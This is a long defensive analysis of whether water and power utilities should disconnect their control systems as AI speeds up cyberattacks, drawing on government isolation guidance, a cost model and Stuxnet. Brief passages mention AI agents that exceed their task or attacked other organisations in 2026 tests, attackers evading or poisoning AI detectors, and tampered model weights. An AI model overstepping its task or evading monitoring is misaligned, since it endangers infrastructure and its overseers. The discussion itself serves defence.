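Fast attacks may also be easy to spot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the UK NCSC's March 2026 view that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin disagrees in part, saying that agents can already study a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Even a noisy attack can succeed if nobody is monitoring the network, so automation helps attackers most against utilities with few IT staff. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a typical water utility with 900 employees has one IT person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's PLCs.

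Once an intruder is inside, AI does not speed up the physical process. A water tower drains at the same rate whether a person or software found the pump controls, so Braham's supply would still have lasted two days. Grid operators have much less time, because a wrongly opened breaker shifts current immediately. The 16-minute run in Booz Allen's laboratory is therefore most troubling for them, and for any utility whose plan depends on staff noticing an intruder and disconnecting in time.

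## The arguments for and against disconnecting

An intruder who can cross a control network in minutes may finish before anyone pulls the cable. Some engineers and officials would therefore remove the connection in advance, at least for the equipment that matters most. Their argument has four premises:

1. Complex software always contains flaws that nobody has found yet.
2. AI finds and uses such flaws faster than utilities can repair them.
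3. The physical harm could be large, and it could hit many utilities at once.
4. A missing connection protects even against unknown flaws, and against AI agents that misbehave, because no message can get through.

Advocates of disconnecting conclude that utilities should remove the network paths to their most vital control systems. This follows only if the protection is worth more than what the connection provides, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is. The best-known advocates made their case before AI could do much hacking, and they proposed less disconnection than their slogans suggest.

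### Danzig's case for simpler systems

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) for a "strategy of abnegation", in which a critical system has only the computing abilities that its core job requires, even if that makes it somewhat slower or less efficient. His example, according to FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014), was the office printer, which may also scan, fax and communicate with other devices over connections that many people don't know about. By the same logic, a controller that only has to keep a tank full doesn't need a built-in web page.

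According to the report's summary, reproduced in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, Danzig would also put people and other non-digital elements into the process, keep backups with different designs, and pay for systems that lose functions gradually instead of all at once. He would use persuasion, government purchasing, subsidies and regulation to get private companies to adopt these methods, but only for systems on which national security depends.

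In a Defense One interview (*Danzig*, 2015), Danzig said he wanted the civilian power grid divided into separate enclaves, so that the whole grid would not go down too readily. He also wanted some analogue components that work without software, such as a pressure gauge with a needle. ExecutiveGov quotes him as saying that an analogue reading stops an attacker from controlling both the equipment and what the operators can see of it. This would help against intruders who keep the control-room screen looking normal while the plant enters an unsafe state. But a gauge gives this protection whether or not the plant is online, and Danzig wanted analogue equipment to complement digital systems, not replace them all.

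### Bochman and consequence-driven engineering

Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, wrote more bluntly in *Internet Insecurity*, a 2018 article for the Harvard Business Review, that vital digital systems with any internet connection "can never be made fully safe". Today's General Counsel's *Cybersecurity Is a Myth, Says Expert* (2018) summarises the remedy: isolate the most important functions from the internet as far as possible, rely on digital technology as little as possible, and add analogue devices and trusted people as a backstop. In a passage quoted in NettedAutomation's *Great Article on Internet Insecurity* (2018), Bochman admitted that this may look like a step backward but called it good engineering.

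INL's method for doing this is consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, traces it to a $300,000 project in 2016. By then, years of work had convinced the laboratory's researchers that nobody could patch every flaw. A team first chooses the few functions that must not fail. It then maps everything those functions depend on, works out how an attacker would reach them, and removes or blocks the routes. At a natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, this narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices whose failure could leave power stations without fuel.

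Florida Power and Light was the first utility to try the method, and INL has since run more than 35 engagements with large utilities and military sites. INL, which developed the method, calls the first trial a success but gives no figures on attacks prevented or money saved.

Some of the method's best examples don't disconnect anything from the network. *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) describes a float switch that cuts a pump's power when the tank is full, even if an intruder controls the PLC. IoT World Today's *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* reports Bochman's example of an analogue vibration sensor that protects a machine from commands that would make it shake itself apart. Such devices can be cheap, but each one blocks only one outcome. The float switch would not stop an intruder from leaving the pump off until the tank ran dry.

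In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021), a specialist in control-system security, was disappointed that INL's method did not mainly aim to reduce the consequences of an attack, even though INL had spent over two years saying that a highly skilled attacker would get in whatever the utility did. The complaint has some force, because a utility that expects intruders to get in should spend heavily on limiting what they can do. Miller and Freeman's guide partly addresses it by giving measures that make it impossible to cause the harmful outcome by digital means priority over those that help staff detect an attack or recover from it.

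INL's current position is more moderate than Bochman's opening line. Steffenson wrote in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* (2026) that AI has made it urgent to limit what attackers can reach, but that the goal is "not to disconnect systems wholesale". The laboratory wants to limit the damage however good the attack is.

### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

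Congress took up the idea after the attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch and two colleagues introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016. The Senate committee report *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) noted that the outage could have been worse and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. *Heinrich Renews Push to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber Attacks*, from Senator Heinrich's office, described a "retro" approach that would replace key computer-connected devices with analogue and human-operated systems. In a statement quoted by Power Magazine, the sponsors said an intruder would then have to physically touch the equipment.

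The version that became law in December 2019 set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories for energy companies that chose to take part. The programme had to evaluate analogue and non-digital controls, purpose-built control systems and physical controls, according to the text of the law reproduced by CustomsMobile. The law authorised $11.5 million in total. It did not require any utility to disconnect or replace anything, and it gave no agency new powers to regulate.

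The law also called for a national engineering strategy, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) published in June 2022. The strategy encourages engineers to consider cyber security throughout the design of energy systems. This approach is much broader than returning to analogue equipment and much easier for the industry to accept.

### Unknown flaws and slow repairs

Complex software almost certainly contains undiscovered flaws. Steffenson points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious ones across every major operating system and web browser. But intruders can use a flaw only if they can reach it, and many don't need one. Those who disrupted American water systems in July 2026 mostly found controllers with weak passwords or none. A utility can fix weak or missing passwords even though its software will always have some flaws.

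Bochman told CyberWire's *A new approach to mission critical systems* (2018) that "if you're targeted, you will be compromised". This may be a sensible assumption for a designer, but it does not mean every targeted utility will suffer harm. Miller and Freeman describe a Ukrainian power company that noticed intruders in its office network months before the 2015 outage. It failed to remove them, but disrupting their work may have spared it from the attack. None of the companies that lost power had noticed anything beforehand.

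The evidence on speed is stronger. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultancy's article from December 2026, collects recent official warnings. CISA said on 30 November that attack tools built on AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the weaknesses they exploit. The UK NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. Microsoft found that one group, which targeted office and cloud accounts rather than pump controllers, had tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases it gained privileged access to cloud systems within three hours of first contact.

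Utilities can't repair their equipment nearly that fast. In testimony printed in the Senate report, an Energy Department official explained that updates are slow and difficult because power systems must run continuously and have components spread over large regions. Ampyx Cyber argues that an owner who can't patch within three days can still decide which equipment can be reached from the internet.

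AI also helps people find and repair flaws. In ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig said that AI automates both attack and defence, and that whoever moves first gains a large but temporary advantage. A manufacturer could use AI to find the flaws in its controllers before intruders do. But this helps an office more than a water plant, because AI does not shorten the wait for a planned shutdown or the drive to a remote pump station. The premise about speed therefore looks sound for control systems, although the attacks seen so far have mostly used old, known weaknesses.

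### Large and simultaneous harm

No known attack on power or water has been both large and simultaneous. The July 2026 intrusions affected more than 100 water systems in one month but did little physical damage. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 left tens of millions of people without power, but no attacker caused them. Together, these events make a large, coordinated attack plausible but do not show how likely it is.

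In *A Rubicon*, a Hoover Institution essay, security specialist Dan Geer gives the best theoretical reason to worry. He argues that hidden links between systems allow one failure to set off others, and that a spreading failure stops only where something lacks the connection that carries it, as a forest fire stops at cleared ground. The abstract adds that redundancy stops a cascade started by a random fault but worsens one started by an intelligent opponent.

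A second, identical controller on a pump protects against wear but adds almost no protection against an intruder who finds a flaw in the first. If each controller has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking down on a given day, both will break down on the same day only once in 10,000 days on average. But a flaw in one is also in the other, whereas a float switch or a person at the site would not share it. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, published a related argument that a society limits its dependence on the internet by keeping simpler alternatives in use.

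AI products could create new shared flaws. Thapa and colleagues warn that otherwise independent organisations may rely on the same models, data sources and update channels, so tampering with one of these could expose them all.

Utilities differ in their equipment, layout and procedures, so an attack designed for one may fail at the next. This variety is a defence, but utilities in a region may have similar systems if they share an installer, and AI makes it easier to adapt an attack to each site. Large simultaneous harm is reasonable to plan for, but it is the least well supported premise in the case for disconnecting.

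### What a missing connection stops

If a controller is disconnected from every network, a remote intruder can't use a flaw in it, whether or not anyone has discovered the flaw. Firewalls and password checks give less certain protection because they run on software that may have flaws of its own. Disconnecting the controller also protects it from an AI agent that goes beyond its task on the office network. The utility doesn't have to predict what the agent will try, provided that the agent can't persuade a person to carry out a command for it.

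There must be no path at all, though. The US National Academies point out that a SCADA system kept off the internet is still indirectly connected to it if it exchanges billing data with office computers that are online. Communications of the ACM published the stronger claim that air gaps don't work in practice, because updates and new programs still have to get in.

Disconnecting also doesn't protect against people who are already inside, faulty equipment or hijacked appliances in customers' homes. Control Global's *Engineering and network security* adds that some attacks damage machinery through legitimate control commands and may involve no malicious software. The premise therefore holds for little besides remote intruders and AI agents outside the control network.

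### What connections provide

Efficiency is the oldest reason to stay connected. Bochman explained that automation lets a handful of people do work that once took a hundred, and that sensors allow a company to run its equipment closer to the limit. Some of that efficiency also improves security. Bochman conceded that being able to send an urgent repair to thousands of devices from one place is "fantastic". But an intruder with a stolen login can use the same channel to send something harmful to every device.

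Steffenson replies that companies have counted the savings but put off counting the risk, because resilience is hard to value until it is needed. Defence also costs more each year as companies add tools and analysts, whereas redesigning a system is a single investment. But the redesign has running costs too if staff must then visit sites they used to check remotely.

Renewable power makes the objection stronger for electricity. When the Senate passed the bill in June 2019, Utility Dive contrasted it with the growth of distributed energy, such as rooftop solar and batteries. Operators can coordinate a few large power stations by phone, but not a million small sources. Wind and solar farms can keep running on local settings when they lose contact, as the Polish farms did in 2025. However, fixed local settings helped to drive up the voltage in the blackout in Spain and Portugal. The case for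 cutting links permanently is therefore much weaker for a grid's control centre than for a town's well.

Connections also let operators warn each other of trouble. In 2003, neighbouring operators had data showing problems in Ohio that the local utility had missed. A private network can still carry such warnings, but a utility that cuts its other links would lose some emergency help, such as a vendor's engineer logging in to find out why a controller has stopped.

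Disconnecting also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, as Volt Typhoon was in some American networks for years. The utility still has to search for the intruder. Disconnecting gives it more time to do that but may prevent outside specialists from helping remotely.

### Whether stronger defences would do more

Some strategists would spend the money on securing the network instead. Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) recommends safer software and "zero trust" designs for key infrastructure. Under zero trust, a system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, even one from its own network. At a water plant, this could stop someone with a stolen office login, or an employee or contractor without permission, from changing a chlorine dose. An air gap would not stop someone already at the plant.

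This is a strong objection, because several of the past intrusions succeeded through one stolen or missing password. But the checks run on software, which may also have unknown flaws, and many old controllers can't check who is sending a command. A utility can put a gateway in front of them, but intruders entered the Polish wind and solar farms through internet-facing gateways. Internal checks and physical limits also work on a disconnected network, so a utility can combine them with isolation.

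Others argue that only AI can keep up with AI-driven attacks, and that AI defences need network connections. American Security Project's *Cloud of War* says that infrastructure operators are falling far behind and need defensive AI agents, and that defenders can prevail if they act quickly. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund such work at vulnerable organisations, including local utilities. If an intruder can gain privileged access in three hours, a small utility whose only IT employee is asleep probably won't respond in time. A service that monitors hundreds of utilities could also use what it learns from attacks on some of them to recognise attacks on others.

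Much of this is compatible with isolation, however. A utility can send a copy of its network traffic out through a data diode, let an outside AI system examine it and receive the results by phone. It can also run a defensive model on site. It loses an outside system's ability to act inside the plant within seconds, but that ability is itself a risk. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column by Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University, notes that attackers have learned to evade AI detectors and could corrupt the data that trains them. Bailey would keep AI in infrastructure but insists on manual overrides and independent monitoring.

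The argument for AI defence is strongest for office networks and control systems that have to stay connected. A pump with no outside connection doesn't need a fast response to a remote attack. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends both more resilient infrastructure and AI in cyber defence, which is sensible as long as one budget can pay for both.

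### When isolation pays for itself

A utility can compare the two sides with a simple test. Isolation pays if:

(p0 − p1) × L > C

Here p0 is the yearly probability of a damaging attack without isolation, p1 is the probability with it, L is the loss from one attack, and C is the yearly cost of isolation. The figures that follow are invented to show how the test works. If isolation lowers the probability from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent and an attack would cost $20 million, the expected saving is 0.015 × $20 million, or $300,000 a year. The utility should isolate if doing so costs less than that each year.

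C has to include what the utility loses by disconnecting as well as what it spends. If losing outside warnings raises the yearly chance of an ordinary $5 million breakdown by 1 percentage point, that adds $50,000 to the cost of isolation.

The result also depends heavily on probabilities that nobody has measured well, so two engineers could honestly disagree about whether to isolate the same plant. If the true figures are ten times smaller, at 0.2 and 0.05 per cent, isolation is worth only $30,000 a year.

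Simultaneous failure changes the result of the test only if it changes the cost of each failure. Suppose that 100 such utilities each face a 2 per cent yearly risk of attack. If the attacks are independent, an average of two utilities suffer one each year. If all 100 share one flaw, they all fail together in one year out of 50, on average, and none fail in the other 49. The average is still two failures a year, so if each still cost $20 million, the test would give the same answer.

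Each utility's losses would rise, because 100 utilities would compete for the same repair crews, spare controllers and bottled water, and outages would last longer. If the loss rose to $60 million each, isolation would be worth $900,000 a year to each utility (0.015 × $60 million), three times as much as before.

Each utility that keeps running also leaves more crews and spare parts for the others. Suppose that the loss per utility rises steadily, from $20 million when one fails to $60 million when all 100 do. The total loss is $6 billion when all 100 fail and $5.9 billion when 99 do. Isolating one utility therefore saves $100 million in an attack that disables all the others. Of this, $60 million is the utility's own loss and $40 million is the others'. Isolation is worth $1.5 million a year in total, but a utility that counts only its own losses will spend no more than $900,000 a year on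 it. This gap is the best economic argument for the subsidies and rules that Danzig proposed.

All of this assumes that the isolation doesn't fail everywhere at once. If all 100 utilities bought the same gateway to separate their networks, a flaw in it could bring back the shared risk they had paid to remove.

### Three positions

People who argue about "disconnecting" are often defending different measures. A permanent air gap removes every connection. Isolation on demand keeps the connections in ordinary times but prepares the utility to cut them and keep operating, for up to three months in the Australian government's guidance. A better-defended connection stays in place, with stronger checks and fewer ways in.

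The table applies the break-even test to each, again with invented figures and a starting risk of 2 per cent a year.

| Position | Yearly risk afterwards | Yearly cost | Net gain if an attack costs $20 million | Net gain if it costs $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent air gap | 0.5% | $350,000 | −$50,000 | $550,000 |
| Isolation on demand | 1% | $80,000 | $120,000 | $520,000 |
| Better-defended connection | 1.2% | $60,000 | $100,000 | $420,000 |

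With these figures, the air gap is the worst choice for an ordinary loss and the best for a very large one. Different figures would change the order, but a larger loss always strengthens the case for the option that lowers the risk most. This is a reason to reserve permanent air gaps for equipment that needs little outside data and whose failure would be disastrous, such as an emergency shutdown system or a hard limit on chemical dosing.

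Isolation on demand suits systems that gain a lot from their connections but can manage without them for a while. Its main weakness is timing. Staff have to recognise the danger and disconnect before the intruder acts, and the intruder may have planted a program months earlier. The plan works worst for the first victim of a fast attack and best when attacks on others provide a warning, as when federal agencies expanded their alert about Iranian-affiliated intruders four days before the Minnesota attacks.

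A better-defended connection is the natural choice for a grid control centre that has to coordinate with its neighbours and thousands of small generators. Ampyx Cyber's version puts the control systems behind a single managed entry point, so staff can monitor and cut the connection in one place. For AI systems that need some access, Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", which limits a system's permissions, its connections and the damage it could do, and keeps a way to undo its actions.

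One utility can use all three, as long as it decides system by system. Miller and Freeman advise a cost-benefit review before any such change, because the change can introduce new risks.

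## How isolation is built and how it fails

A pump controller may have a single network cable and still depend on an office server for its clock, its operators' passwords and the backup copy of its program. A utility has to find and remove such dependencies before it can isolate a system. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes ASD's ACSC, published the most detailed public instructions in a guide to isolating vital systems on 28 July 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists ASD's partners as the cyber security centres of Canada, Britain and New Zealand, plus CISA and the FBI.

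The Australian document that set the three-month target in October 2025 also gave operators the goal of being able to rebuild their vital systems quickly and completely. The July guide explains how to isolate those systems. The guide is only advice because ASD is not a regulator, as iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* notes.

### Deciding what has to keep running

ASD's ACSC divides the work into six steps:

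1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and set a target for how much power or water they must receive.
3. Group equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to threats.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and find the places where staff could cut it.
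5. Build the separation and the isolation points.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

Suppose a town uses 20 million litres of water a day, but the hospital, the fire service and a basic household supply need only 8 million. If one of the treatment works' two lines can produce 10 million, the vital systems are the intake pumps, that line's controllers and chlorine dosing, and the pumps that feed the town's mains. The second line and the customer website can stop. An operator has to take the first two steps together, because it can't identify the smallest set of systems until it decides how much water is enough. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes CISA's version of the programme as starting with the customers, perhaps for this reason.

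Grouping equipment into zones separates a chlorine controller from a gate camera, whose failure would do far less harm. Staff then map the connections, which takes the most patience. For each connection, they record who owns it, what data it carries, how long the utility could manage without it and how much data loss the utility could tolerate. The utility might manage for weeks without a billing link but only minutes without one that carries chlorine alarms. Staff also keep the router settings and an emergency phone number for whoever is at the other end.

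### Dependencies that break isolation

In the fifth step, the utility gives its control network its own switches, routers and servers. This physical separation has to come before isolation, because staff can't disconnect the office network from a switch that both networks need. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also wants operators to manage backup power, cooling and physical security from their most critical networks. Otherwise, somebody with access to the office network could shut down the control room's computers by turning off their cooling.

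A company can lose its service even if intruders never reach the control system. In 2021, intruders breached the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, causing a week of fuel shortages on the East Coast. In its October 2025 document, ASD's ACSC treats the shutdown as evidence of how far office and control systems depend on each other.

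Some of these dependencies fail as soon as staff pull the cable. One physical server may run both the control-room screens and the payroll as virtual computers, so switching off the office's server also switches off the screens. Other dependencies take weeks to fail. Operators' logins may rely on a directory in the office network, and devices may identify themselves with digital certificates that expire. A certificate with five weeks left would still work during a weekend isolation test, but devices would start rejecting each other's messages in the sixth week.

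Timekeeping also fails slowly. A computer clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or just over two and a half minutes in 90 days. If another clock runs slow by the same amount, the two will be more than five minutes apart by then, and Microsoft's widely used login system rejects a gap that large by default. Grid engineers would have trouble much sooner, because they compare substation records to the millisecond to work out how a fault spread. A clock with this drift is off by a millisecond after 50 seconds. An isolated network therefore needs its own reliable clock.

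Backups are often kept on office network storage, where an intruder can destroy them before anyone disconnects the control systems. ASD's ACSC wants operators to keep tested offline copies of firmware, settings and procedures, and to store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly.

A backup may still be useless without a software licence. According to Rockwell Automation's *What happens when an Execution license is absent or expired*, licence-protected parts of a program won't load on a controller that lacks the required licence, but a controller that loses the licence while running logs only minor faults. So a plant could run normally for six weeks, lose a controller to a power surge and then find that the program won't load on the spare. GE's *Local License Server Overview* describes a partial remedy, a licence server on the plant's own network that doesn't need a constant internet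 connection, although activating a licence may require internet access. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA has asked suppliers to look for licence and contract terms that could prevent isolation or recovery.

### Five stages of disconnection

ASD's ACSC illustrates the isolation plan with a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages. The agency lists only what the company cuts at each stage, so the other two columns in this table are based on how transmission companies usually work.

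| Stage | What the company cuts | What still works | What staff must do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to control systems | The control room, the substations and all data links | On-call engineers travel to the site to change settings. |
| 2 | Access to control systems from other computers on the premises | The control room and automatic data feeds to the office | Engineers walk to a terminal inside the control network. |
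| 3 | Every link between control systems and other networks | The control room and links to other grid companies' control systems | Staff copy out meter readings and maintenance records, and carry in updates. |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other companies' control systems | The most important links to neighbours and the system operator | Staff exchange routine schedules and readings by phone. |
| 5 | All remaining outside links | Local protection, and the control room's own links to its substations | Staff agree power flows and switching with neighbours by phone or radio. |

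The first two stages cost little and would block a common route for intruders. In Ukraine in 2015, intruders used employees' remote logins to get from the office network into the control rooms. Forgotten dependencies are likely to appear at the third stage, when the control systems lose access to the office's servers. At the fifth stage, the company also loses automatic readings from its neighbours. In Ohio in 2003, such readings showed trouble that the local utility missed.

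The company has to decide in advance what triggers each stage. It might start the first when the government issues a warning and the third when intruders attack a neighbour. ASD's ACSC recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only one may miss a dependency they share. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan in a secure place, because staff may not be able to open a file on an office server they have just disconnected.

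iTnews contrasts this with Ukraine, where engineers isolated substations by hand during the attacks of 2015 and 2016. They were improvising under attack and had no tested plan to follow.

### Why three months, and why full isolation comes last

Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at ASD, told iTnews that a company might disconnect its billing system for a week or two without much harm, but not for three months. The three-month target is meant for planning and doesn't predict how long an attack would last. To meet it, managers have to work out which systems they need to keep water or power flowing and which ones only the business needs. The target also gives a company time to prepare for a longer crisis.

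An isolated utility can get through a weekend with expired certificates, missing spares and unpaid invoices, but over three months it has to replace failed parts, buy chemicals and train new staff. ASD's ACSC advises operators to check beforehand whether their contracts give them priority over their suppliers' other customers.

Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". It interrupts every automatic process that crosses the boundary and leaves other organisations without the utility's data. Cutting the most exposed routes first removes much of the danger with less disruption.

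This order assumes that the threat builds gradually. An intruder as fast as the AI model in Booz Allen's laboratory would leave no time for five separate decisions, so a utility needs someone on every shift with the authority to go straight to the last stage. ASD's ACSC requires companies to be able to isolate completely, even if they plan to disconnect gradually.

### What an intruder would have to defeat

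The barriers a utility can put around its control network differ mainly in whether they rely on software, hardware or having no link.

| Barrier | What an intruder would have to defeat | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual networks on a shared switch | The switch or the system that manages it | One wrong setting can join the networks. |
| Firewall | Its software, or a login that it accepts | It may pass a harmful command that looks legitimate. |
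| Encryption over a shared line | The secret keys, or the device at either end | The line can fail, and encryption can't restore it. |
| Data diode | The hardware, which requires access to the site | False data can still travel in the permitted direction. |
| Full disconnection | The checks on people and devices entering the site | A program planted earlier can keep running. |

ASD's ACSC has the same doubts about systems that configure a whole network from one central program as about virtual networks. Such a system saves work, but an intruder who takes it over can change the divisions throughout the network.

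The UK NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 with partners in six other countries, describes modern firewalls that can inspect industrial commands as well as block addresses. Such a firewall could let an office computer read a tank's level but block a command to start the pump. To inspect encrypted messages, the firewall has to decrypt them, so anyone who controls it may be able to read or alter them. The firewall also needs regular updates and sits at the edge of the network, where attackers can reach it most easily.

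A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The detector can't send light back, so the diode blocks even the replies that ordinary network software expects. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping these two-way exchanges.

The sender also never learns that a message was lost, but engineers can compensate by repeating messages. If the link loses one message in 1,000 at random, sending every reading twice reduces the loss to one reading in a million.

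A diode guarantees only the direction in which data flows. If it points inward, perhaps to bring in weather data, a harmful file can come through as easily as a forecast. The NCSC also advises against a common workaround, in which engineers install one diode in each direction and use software to manage the exchange. This restores a two-way connection whose safety again depends on software.

An outward diode can stay in use during isolation. The NCSC recommends this for data whose loss would create unsafe conditions or affect the whole country, and ASD's ACSC allows for it too. A transmission company at the fifth stage could still send its readings to the system operator this way, but it would have to get instructions by phone.

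### Why widely spread grids stay partly connected

A water works on a single site can isolate itself by cutting every connection that crosses the site boundary. A transmission company may have hundreds of substations, and its control room can't operate them without communications. To isolate itself, such a company has to keep its internal network and cut everything else, which works only if it controls the communication lines between its sites.

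ASD's ACSC suggests that companies that own fibre along their whole route reserve a pair of fibres for vital systems, or a separate wavelength of light within a shared fibre. The agency accepts that physical isolation is not feasible for companies that rent lines from a phone company for at least some sites. It tells them to treat the rented lines as hostile and encrypt everything that crosses them.

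The encryption should run on a device separate from the controller. ASD's ACSC gives no reason for this, but the NCSC advises against relying on obsolete equipment for security, and many controllers are old. A utility can also replace a separate device without stopping the pump or breaker behind it.

Encryption stops the phone company, or an intruder in its network, from reading messages or changing them unnoticed, but it doesn't keep the line working. In July 2026, an outage at Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, cut calls and data for millions of people and disrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains. A grid company with encrypted links over such a network would still have lost contact with its substations. Operators that use rented lines therefore need an emergency plan for losing them.

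The guide describes continued operation in isolation as the required end state, but accepts that some operators with dispersed sites can't fully achieve it. For them, it recommends stronger defences at the boundary and the ability to rebuild a system quickly after an intrusion. The operator of a large grid will probably isolate the control centre and the most important substations, and protect the links to the rest as well as it can.

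### Stuxnet

The best-known attack on an isolated plant took place at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enriched uranium. A malicious program called Stuxnet got into the plant's control system and made the equipment run outside its safe range. The nuclear security analyst Van Dine calls the attack the first targeted cyber attack to physically damage highly sensitive infrastructure. Many observers attribute it to the United States and Israel.

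Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, wrote that the control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet and concluded that Stuxnet would have had to arrive on a removable drive, which staff may have carried in unknowingly. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an analysis that identifies the weak point as contractors, who had legitimate access to the plant but weaker security. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports a Dutch newspaper's finding that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence may have used a water pump to deliver Stuxnet. Nobody has publicly confirmed the exact route, but in each account a person brought the malware into the plant.

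The damage Stuxnet did is also uncertain. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, and poor manufacturing could have contributed. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months.

*To kill a centrifuge*, by the industrial control security specialist Langner, explains why operators could miss the attack. An early version of the program showed them recorded readings from normal operation while the equipment was under strain. Isolation does not protect against this, but a separate analogue gauge of the kind Danzig recommends might.

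Langner criticises people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps, antivirus software and security updates, saying they had not understood the attack. His criticism is a fair warning to any site that a capable state wants to damage, but it is less convincing for a small water utility, whose most likely intruders look for controllers they can reach from the internet.

The air gap at Natanz also made the attack much harder. The attackers had to learn the plant's design in detail and build most of their decisions into the program, because they could not rely on a live connection to correct it. Langner notes that Iran later changed the equipment's layout in ways that would have made the early version of the program useless.

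### Forgotten links, memory sticks and visitors

An isolated network can also have a connection that nobody remembers. A supplier may have fitted a mobile modem years ago, or a router may still hold an old route to the office. If each of a region's 200 substations has a 1 per cent chance of an undocumented link, the chance that at least one has such a link is about 87 per cent. ASD's ACSC therefore tells operators to keep checking after they disconnect. Staff should inspect the routers' lists of known paths and regularly try to reach the control network from the office and the office from the control network. An alarm should sound if either attempt succeeds.

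Removable media become more important after disconnection, because updates, reports and program changes can no longer travel over the network. In 2008, an infected memory stick in a laptop at a US military command spread malware to classified and unclassified systems, and the clean-up took nearly 14 months. Many plants first scan each stick on a separate computer, which engineers call a sheep dip. ASD's ACSC warns that this computer may stop receiving updates during isolation. By the third month, its scanner might not recognise malware that appeared after isolation began.

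Suppliers can bring the same danger in person. The NCSC advises utilities to check whether their contracts let them replace remote support with site visits. Site visits close the supplier's network connection but bring more outside engineers and laptops into the plant, the kind of access Stuxnet exploited. A utility can reduce the risk by lending visitors a laptop that never leaves the site. It should also ask for a full list of the parts in equipment it buys, since an undocumented modem could undo the isolation.

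An employee who already has access doesn't need to cross the gap. The NCSC recommends dividing duties so that no one person or system controls every part of a critical function. One engineer might write a change to the chlorine controller's program, and another would have to approve and load it. People can also keep their access after leaving a job, as the sewage attacks in Maroochy Shire showed.

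Isolated systems also fall behind on security updates. Staff may tolerate this while nothing outside can reach the systems, but the missing updates become dangerous when the utility reconnects. After three months of isolation, intruders may have tools to exploit flaws that the utility has had no chance to repair, and AI has shortened the time needed to build them. Staff should install and test the updates before restoring any links, then reconnect in stages.

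The last weakness is that an outside security company can no longer monitor the network for intruders, just when the utility has most reason to suspect one. An outward data diode can keep sending out monitoring data, but someone at the plant has to act on any warning. If an intruder planted a program before the disconnection, staff may have to rebuild the affected systems from clean copies, which is why ASD's ACSC made rebuilding its second goal in 2025.

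### AI inside the isolated network

Some AI models can run on a server at the plant, without a cloud service. Keeping such a model inside the isolated network removes several risks. A failure at the AI company can't stop the model, and the company can't suddenly change it. Remote intruders can't send it instructions, and it can't send plant data out. If the model runs an agent, the agent can't reach and attack other organisations, as some agents did during security tests in 2026.

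Isolation does not prevent the model's own mistakes. A model that misreads a dirty sensor will recommend the wrong chemical dose with or without an internet connection. Isolation may make some mistakes more common, because it can cut off outside data that many models depend on. A local model that forecasts electricity demand could be badly wrong after a week without weather data, and its forecasts might look as reliable as before, so operators need to see how old the data is.

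Someone can also tamper with a model before it arrives. The scanner at the gate checks for malicious programs, but a model is mostly a long list of numbers, and changing some of them can alter its advice without adding any malicious code. Staff can use a digital signature to check that the file matches what the supplier sent, but not that the supplier's own copy was sound. They should also run the model on cases with known answers, such as last winter's peak demand, before they rely on it.

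An AI agent can still do harm within the isolated network. If the network has no internal divisions, the agent may be able to reach every controller on it. The NCSC says monitoring and analytics systems should observe and analyse, not issue commands. A utility can enforce this by sending readings through a data diode to the AI's own server. Operators would read its advice on a separate screen and enter any change themselves.

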